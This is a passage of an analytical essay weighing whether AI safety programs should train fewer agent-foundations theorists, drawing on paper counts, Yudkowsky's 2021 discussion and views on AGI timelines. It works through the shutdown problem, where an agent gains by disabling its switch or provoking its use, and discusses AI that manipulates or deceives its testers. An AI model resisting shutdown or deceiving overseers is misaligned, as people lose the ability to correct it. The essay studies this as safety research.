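The last row is the product of the two rows above it (0.176 × 34 = 5.98 and 0.006 × 1,282 = 7.7). The counts must be whole numbers, and only six and eight give the published percentages when rounded. Silva counts 37 agent foundations papers over the six years, which leaves 23 for 2021 to 2024, or about six a year. The number of agent foundations papers per year therefore stayed almost flat, and their share fell almost entirely because the total number of papers grew.

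Agent foundations' output stayed flat, and its share of papers fell. The conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so agent foundations would have needed about 17 papers in 2025 to keep its share of all accepted papers and about 226 to keep its share of safety papers. It was never going to grow that much, because the safety total rose with the arrival of chat models that thousands of researchers could experiment on.

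The paper count can't show the effect of losing mentors at MATS. Trainees take time to publish, and people who were already researchers before 2023 may have written most of the 2025 papers. Having fewer trainees could still lower the count later.

The small numbers also make the count sensitive to individual papers. Silva marks years with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable, and 2020 had 34, so one paper changes that year's share by about three percentage points. If two of the 2025 papers were misclassified, there would be no increase.

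Mistakes of that size are fairly likely because language models sorted the papers from their titles and abstracts. One model checked whether safety or ethics was a main concern of each paper, and a related model assigned a subject to each paper that passed. A model from another developer repeated the work on a sample and chose the same broad subject group 85% of the time. It also agreed 85% of the time on whether safety was central enough for a paper to count, but much of that agreement could have been chance. One of the study's authors settled disagreements about the labels behind its main findings, but agent foundations was not one of those labels.

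The definition may also miss some theory. A proof about how agents reason might not mention safety in its abstract, and the models would have classified it as general machine learning. Each safety paper also had only one main subject, so a theoretical paper on how several AI systems could cooperate safely might be among the 19 that Silva counts under multi-agent safety.

The largest omission in Silva's study is work published outside the main conference tracks, including workshop papers, journal articles and preprints. None of the ten conferences it covers is devoted to learning theory or decision theory. A count like this also misses the online posts of Dovetail's first fellows. MATS names three audiences for its Theory track: the agent foundations and alignment theory communities, alignment teams at AI developers, and academic venues for formal work. Someone writing for either of the first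 two has little reason to submit to a machine learning conference.

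## Whether training fewer theorists harms the field

Agent foundations papers haven't become rarer at the main conferences, so any harm from training fewer theorists is mostly still to come. People who expect serious harm usually think future AI systems will differ so much from today's that current experiments are a poor guide to them. Those who expect little harm tend to think researchers learn more from a year of experiments than from a year of theory, and some now add that AI systems will soon do the theory themselves.

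### Methods that may stop working

Much of the worry is that safety methods tested only on today's models may fail on more capable ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, described this problem in a September 2021 chat with invited researchers, *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. He imagined a developer training a young AI system to expect that 2 + 2 = 5 in a few special contexts, then making it far more capable without retraining it. Yudkowsky predicted that the stronger system would realize that ordinary arithmetic applies there too, because whatever makes it good at arithmetic would generalize better than those exceptions. He thought training a system not to manipulate people would fail in the same way. Training can remove the manipulation that people notice in a weak system, but a much stronger one could find forms that nobody notices, and might kill people before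 they could retrain it.

One anonymous participant replied that any system good enough to help with hard problems would already need deeper corrections than a patch, and that faults of this kind would show up early. Researchers can test part of this now by training a safe behavior into a small model, improving the model's abilities without repeating the safety training, and measuring how much of the behavior survives. If it usually survived, the participant's view would be more plausible. But Yudkowsky was concerned with systems that can fool the people testing them, and nobody can safely build one as a test.

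Theorists hope for results that hold however capable a system becomes. Yudkowsky praised Stuart Armstrong, a former MATS mentor, for his work on the shutdown problem, the problem of building an agent that lets people switch it off. Suppose an agent scores 10 for finishing its task and *s* for being switched off, and there is a 30% chance that people will press the switch. The agent's expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3*s* if it leaves the switch alone and 10 if it disables the switch. It gains by disabling the switch whenever *s* is below 10, and by provoking people into pressing it whenever *s* is above 10. Setting *s* to exactly 10 removes both incentives, but the agent then has no reason to repair a broken switch, and 10 is the right number only for this task.

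That calculation doesn't depend on how the agent works internally, so theorists can study the problem without a dangerous system. As far as Yudkowsky knew in 2021, every attempt to solve it had failed.

Manheim (2023), in *A Defense of Work on Mathematical AI Safety*, used similar reasoning to argue for more theory. He accepted that policy, limited deployment and human oversight might keep roughly human-level AI under control for a decade or two. He didn't think they would be enough for superintelligence, so he wanted people to work on that problem in the meantime. He also argued that language model safety was no longer badly short of money and that people suited to mathematical work were often less suited to machine learning. If so, the field gains little by moving them into machine learning. MATS likewise says its Theory track is for problems that "will still matter when AI systems are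 far more capable", but it presents this as a bet.

Theory could also fail to apply to future systems. MIRI's Nate Soares predicted that the first minds people build will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" without a clearly separate goal, as quoted by an anonymous commenter on Altair's essay *Agent foundations* (2025). If he is right, a theory of tidy agents may describe the first dangerous systems no better than experiments on today's chatbots do. The shutdown calculation, for example, assumes an agent that maximizes a single score. Theorists could reply that a messy system might become tidier as it improves itself, but that is also a prediction about systems nobody has seen.

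MATS could check Manheim's claim about people more easily than his claim about superintelligence, because some successful applicants select both Theory and Empirical. If mentors rated these applicants equally highly in theory and empirical streams over several cohorts, moving a theorist into experiments would give the field a good experimenter, and the loss would depend on the value of the theory given up. If they did much worse in empirical streams, Manheim would be right that moving theorists there gains little.

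The other argument for concern is that lost skills take years to rebuild. Altair wrote in 2025 that after more than three years on his research, he still had no theory that made strong claims and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more years. If a field loses its mentors in such a subject, replacing them may take a decade, and the renewal model shows how long a shortage can stay hidden.

A sudden supply of trained mathematicians could shorten the wait. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post by someone who works among them, describes leading researchers who fear that AI will take over their work and now ask, "So what should I do now?" Some might welcome a new subject, but senior mathematicians are also leaving for the large AI developers, which can pay more than most nonprofits. Those who did move into agent foundations would still need the philosophical half of what Demski looks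 for in a trainee. Iliad selects its fellows for mathematical strength, so it could measure how long a good mathematician takes to produce something that other agent foundations researchers build on. If that takes about a year, the field can cut its theory training now and reverse the decision later with limited harm.

### The case for the move to experiments

In about 2013, according to Manheim, AI safety consisted almost entirely of "obscure mathematical investigations of hypothetical agentic systems". Researchers had little else to study until language models gave them systems that could plan, deceive and follow instructions, at least to some extent, and that anyone could easily query. Even if theory was as valuable as before, experiments had become much more useful, and a program that kept all its places in theory would have ignored a large change in what newcomers could find out.

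The shift toward empirical training is even easier to justify if theory produced little despite starting earlier. Manheim's main reply was that many machine learning projects in safety investigate problems that foundational research identified years before. That is plausible for deception and for measures that become unreliable once a system optimizes for them. But the early work on both was mostly conceptual argument, so it supports training philosophers at least as much as mathematicians. Yudkowsky credited people at MIRI with some useful ideas, including quantilization, a cautious way of choosing plans that Cecilia Wood later examined at PIBBSS.

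Shallow Review lists 10 papers in agent foundations and 4 on tiling agents, a small output from a small number of people, but these counts don't measure quality. A fairer test would trace the origins of the safety methods that AI developers now use. If almost none came from agent foundations, the program directors who moved places away from it made a good decision. If several did, after a delay of ten years or so, counting recent results would understate the value of theory.

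Some empirical subjects could also do badly on this test. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that Google DeepMind effectively pulled back from some of its work in mechanistic interpretability, once the most common subject at MATS. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in the subject misguided and attributed it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and certain grantmakers. Transformer argues that safety research is concentrated in a few areas and should be more varied. On that view, the evidence justified leaving theory but not having everyone move to the same area.

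The article also criticizes theory. It lists the idea that AI systems will be "rational agents" among the unsubstantiated claims historically endorsed by LessWrong, the forum where much agent foundations work appears.

The last premise is that time is short, and people usually cite Yudkowsky for it. Manheim summarized him as saying that timelines are too short for agent foundations to have a significant impact. Yudkowsky's own words in the 2021 chat were somewhat different: he said he didn't have "very long timelines" and gave no date. A preface to the transcript quotes Soares, who put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with roughly human breadth of ability, at about 85% by 2070 and thought it could take two years or twenty. Yudkowsky was more worried that alignment research would lag behind AI development. He expected it to fall so far behind in the remaining years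 that everybody would die.

One participant defended the value of solving small problems. Yudkowsky replied that they probably agreed about what solving small problems could add up to "over decades", but that the participant expected the field to have more decades and an easier problem. But he didn't recommend experiments instead. He thought almost everybody in the field was doing work that would be useless on a superintelligent system. He thought Paul Christiano's foundational ideas were all wrong, but that with ten more people like Christiano "something might go right". He said more money would mostly buy more low-quality work.

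MIRI's later decisions follow the same pattern. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) dates the start of its retreat from alignment research to late 2020 and 2021, before SERI had announced its first trial. MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development, so it made communication and policy its priority rather than experiments on language models. If MIRI's timelines are a reason to train fewer theorists, they are probably also a reason to train fewer experimenters.

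A better argument for favoring experiments if timelines are short compares theory with what a newcomer could do instead. In the discussion of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, one commenter pointed out that every hour spent on deep theory is an hour not spent on monitoring existing systems, governance or coordination. He guessed that short timelines reduce the usefulness of long-term research by a factor of ten.

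Agent foundations researchers disagree about AGI timelines. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI, put the chance of AGI at 3% to 10% within about 10 to 15 years and at 40% to 45% over the following 45 years, with a median of around 2075 (*Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*). He later debated the question with Demski in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*. Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. He described progress from about elementary-school writing with GPT-1 in 2018 to undergraduate level with GPT-4 in 2023, but acknowledged large caveats, such as GPT-4's mistakes in basic arithmetic.

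This difference matters for theory. Suppose agent foundations needs 25 years to produce useful results. If the probability Benson-Tilsen assigns to later years is spread evenly, he would give AGI roughly a 15% to 20% chance of arriving first, which leaves theorists about an 80% chance of having enough time. Someone who gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving within 25 years would leave them a 20% chance. The expected value of theory would be about four times as high on the first view, though still above zero on the second. New evidence about AI progress can therefore change how many theorists the field should train, even if it has no bearing on the quality of their work.

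### How quickly theorists need feedback

Ammann, who thought theorists often lose their way without experiments, proposed that a theory is good enough when people can use it to design things that reliably do what they intended.

Adam Scholl asked about Darwin, Carnot and Shannon in the discussion under *Why I funded PIBBSS* because he thought the empirical feedback behind new scientific paradigms had often looked nothing like normal practice at the time. He agreed that most of the work behind those paradigms had involved such feedback somehow.

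Teixeira thought they disagreed less than one might expect, and mainly about how strange those methods had looked to contemporaries. He opposed the idea that, because nobody can observe a superintelligence, researchers must philosophize for a long time before they touch any data. He also called today's deep learning systems "proxies" for the AI that people worry about, and said forgetting this leads to mistakes.

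Darwin's career offers some support to each side. He based his theory on five years of observations from the *Beagle* voyage, but then took more than twenty years to publish *On the Origin of Species*. A training program that expects results in 10 to 12 weeks could easily accept his specimen collecting but lose patience with the years of work that followed.

Altair defends a more extreme position than Scholl's. He wrote that he found it "hard to even think of" how experiments would be relevant to his work. He studies agency, which he thinks doesn't depend on what an agent is made of, and he believes people already have the information they need but don't yet understand it. He spends his time reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to state and prove theorems.

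In reply to the essay, the anonymous commenter argued that humans and current AI models are both somewhat agentic, and that researchers can test the models very cheaply. If a theory of agency explains nothing about either, there is little reason to expect it to work on AGI. The commenter added that many elegant mathematical models of complicated systems fail for each one that succeeds, and that mathematics alone can't show which will succeed. People also tend to remember the abstract ideas that proved useful and forget the rest.

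Another commenter, aysja, answered with a list of concepts that came largely from thought, including Einstein's work on simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. Aysja added that most experiments are discarded too. The anonymous commenter replied that scientists had then checked and corrected those theories by experiment. That is true, but the experiments often came years later. The examples therefore support theorists working for a long time without experiments more than they support theorists never testing their ideas.

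Altair's own model was the theory of computation, and he wrote that Alan Turing had developed it in order to build better computers. Two commenters corrected him, saying that Turing was trying to settle a problem in pure logic and did his practical work afterward. The correction arguably helps Altair's case, since it means that theory produced something very useful even though Turing wasn't aiming at the application. But computation may have been unusually easy to formalize, as the anonymous commenter suggested.

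A third commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, offered Kleiber's law as a comparison less favorable to theory. Biologists had observed that an animal's energy use rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its mass, so an animal 16 times as heavy uses about eight times as much energy. Theorists later derived the rule from the way bodies distribute resources. If agency is like metabolism, someone will have to find the regularities before theorists can explain them.

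Altair clarified in his replies that he used "experiments" to mean things like running code on neural networks, and said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. Both sides would therefore judge a theory by its predictions, but they still disagree about how long to wait for such a theory.

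A small example already exists. Cole Wyeth, another commenter, predicted from theory that language models would be fairly good at a task based on Solomonoff induction, an idealized way of predicting any sequence. The method considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far and gives a program *n* bits long a weight of 2^−*n*, so shorter programs count more. Wyeth said that models had apparently done reasonably well at such predictions without extra training. He called the connection very loose, and said that "learning foundations" might describe the idea better than agent foundations.

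To settle the wider dispute, theorists could publish predictions about people or language models that rival theories don't make, and give a date by which they expect to test them. A training program could also pair half its theory trainees with an experimental partner and, several years later, ask outside reviewers which half had produced more ideas that others used. The groups would be tiny, so only a large difference would be informative.

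### What the newer theory teaches

Singular learning theory and computational mechanics are the best-known attempts to tie theory closely to experiments. Whether they preserve the skills used in agent foundations depends on the skill.

Computational mechanics has the closer connection. Suppose a machine is in one of two hidden modes, with equal probability. It prints 1 or 0, with an 80% chance of 1 in mode A and a 20% chance in mode B. After reading 1, an ideal observer gives mode A an 80% chance. After reading 1 then 0, or 0 then 1, the observer is back at 50%. Those two histories lead to the same predictions, so a good predictor can treat them as one. The theory describes which histories belong together for much more complicated sources, and researchers can check whether a trained network groups them the same way internally.

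A trainee on that kind of project learns to reason about how an agent should form beliefs, which is part of agent foundations. But the machine in the example only observes: it has no goals to preserve, makes no choices that affect what it will observe, and never has to decide whether to trust a smarter machine. A trainee could therefore become very good at computational mechanics without studying the shutdown problem.

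Singular learning theory is further away, because it studies how learning depends on the shape of a model's best settings. MATS's stream in it asks theoretical applicants for research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. That experience teaches people to prove things, but gives them less practice in deciding what a word like "goal" or "trust" should mean before there is anything to prove. Demski's trainees have to do this from the start.

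Funders find such work easy to understand. Through its Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) seeks a theory of how training unfolds, including which few variables describe a network as it learns and whether researchers can forecast the outcome of a training run. Researchers could check their answers on real networks within months.

Kidd named both Adam Shai's computational mechanics and Martín Soto's decision theory among PIBBSS's highlights, but only Shai's agenda, which included experiments, became a MATS stream. One pair can't establish a pattern, but agendas that produce results quickly may be more likely to continue in programs that have to show results. If so, the newer theory will tend to replace agent foundations even where nobody thinks it is a substitute.

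Following trainees from both kinds of stream could show whether the newer streams are preserving a reserve of theorists. They are doing so if people from singular learning theory regularly move into agent foundations, or can spot a bad definition in an agent foundations paper as reliably as Demski's trainees can. If neither is true, MATS should not count the newer streams' places as replacements for the ones it lost.

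### AI systems as theorists

*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that if AI systems will soon do research, an agenda that people have no hope of finishing can still be worth starting, because a half-developed theory gives the AI a direction to pursue. Without one, people would have to rely on the AI's judgment about what to study. This argument would strengthen the case for agent foundations more than for interpretability or control, which may be useful sooner anyway.

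Commenters raised serious doubts about the argument. Current theory might be misguided, and handing it to capable AI could entrench the mistake. The argument is also convenient for people who already do theory, as one of them noted. And if nobody knows how to trust the AI, its alignment research may be untrustworthy too.

Mathematics is a favorable case because people can check it. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*, written in 2024, predicted that AI would improve especially fast at formally verified mathematics, in which a computer program checks every step of a proof. Developers can therefore train a model on millions of attempted proofs without a person grading them. The author hoped this progress would revive theoretical alignment even on short timelines.

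Results from 2026 seem to support that prediction for mathematics, though the evidence is uneven. According to AI Beat's *The 2026 Prediction*, Claude took about an hour to find an algorithm for a problem about directed graphs that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had worked on for weeks without solving. Knuth wrote the proof himself, and Claude and another AI agent then helped verify the theorem in Lean, a proof-checking language. AI Beat also reports that the mathematician Terence Tao credited ChatGPT Pro with a proof in a paper on real analysis. Tao presumably checked that proof by reading it himself.

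Other claims are weaker. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* describes daily news of amateurs getting GPT to prove career-defining theorems. It may well be accurate about the mood among mathematicians, but it doesn't verify any particular proof.

AI is already part of theory training. A trainee on a MATS extension, mentored by Richard Ngo, wrote *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), which studies how a person whose preferences are consistent over time can still end up in a bad arrangement with their future selves. The trainee said they did the mathematics "with substantial AI assistance".

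AI models seemed much less useful for producing new ideas in agent foundations. Answering a March 2026 question, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, a theorist who works with David Lorell said that models were most useful for finding known facts and sometimes combined a few of them into a dense proof. For anything novel, the theorist found them "almost always useless" because they produced sentences that sounded relevant but made no sense. Asked later about the newer models Fable and Sol, the theorist said they were clearly better at what earlier models already did fairly well, and that tests on other tasks were still going on. This assessment could be out of date within months.

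Even with a perfect prover, someone would still have to choose the definitions. Suppose someone defines a trustworthy AI as one that gives correct answers to every question a person can check. The prover could produce useful-looking theorems about such systems, and Lean would accept them all. But a system that lied about everything nobody can check would also meet the definition. A proof checker can't catch this, because finding the flaw requires comparing the formal statement with what people mean by trust.

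AI could propose definitions too, but Yudkowsky's objection applies to them. In the 2021 chat, participants suggested that people could check an AI's arguments and proofs without being able to produce them. He answered that an untrustworthy superintelligence could argue persuasively for false conclusions, so people would need some reason to believe it was aligned before they read its arguments. Formal mathematics is safer than essays in this respect because Lean checks proofs mechanically, but a reviewer deciding whether a definition is right could still be persuaded to accept a wrong one.

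How many theorists the field needs therefore depends partly on how they spend their time. Suppose AI makes proving things ten times as fast but doesn't help with choosing problems or judging definitions. If judgment takes up a share *j* of a theorist's time, each theorist's output is multiplied by

1 / (*j* + (1 − *j*)/10)

The table applies this to a group that has shrunk from six theorists to two. Before AI, six theorists produced six units of work a year.

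| Share of time spent on judgment | Output per theorist | Output of two theorists |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.6 | 7.1 |
| 40% | 2.2 | 4.3 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Two theorists with AI match the old six only if judgment takes about a quarter of their time or less. Altair's description of his work suggests a much higher share, since he says he discards even more work before it becomes a theorem than after. Theorists could settle this by recording how they spend their hours for a few months.

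That calculation holds only if the two who remain have good judgment. People may develop judgment mainly by proving things and finding out which definitions don't produce useful results. If so, trainees who hand their proofs to AI could miss the training they need to supervise it. Nobody has tested this. Mentors could have some trainees work the proofs by hand while others use AI, and later compare how well the two groups catch planted errors in definitions.

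Somebody would also have to decide which problems the AI works on. One commenter on the 2025 post expected the leaders of AI companies to decide, because they would control the AIs doing the research, and thought theorists should start convincing them now. Another disagreed, arguing that as long as one company keeps selling access to models nearly as good as its best, anyone can have them work on agent foundations, and the scarce resource will be people who know how to direct them.

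Others replied that companies might stop selling their best models, or might use most of their computing power themselves. If progress sped up, even a 90-day lag in access could leave outside researchers with far weaker systems. A nonprofit with money and theorists, such as Resolution, would be in a better position than an independent researcher with a subscription. But if neither the companies nor the nonprofits employed anyone trained in agent foundations, nobody would ask AI systems to do the right part of the work, even if the systems could do it.
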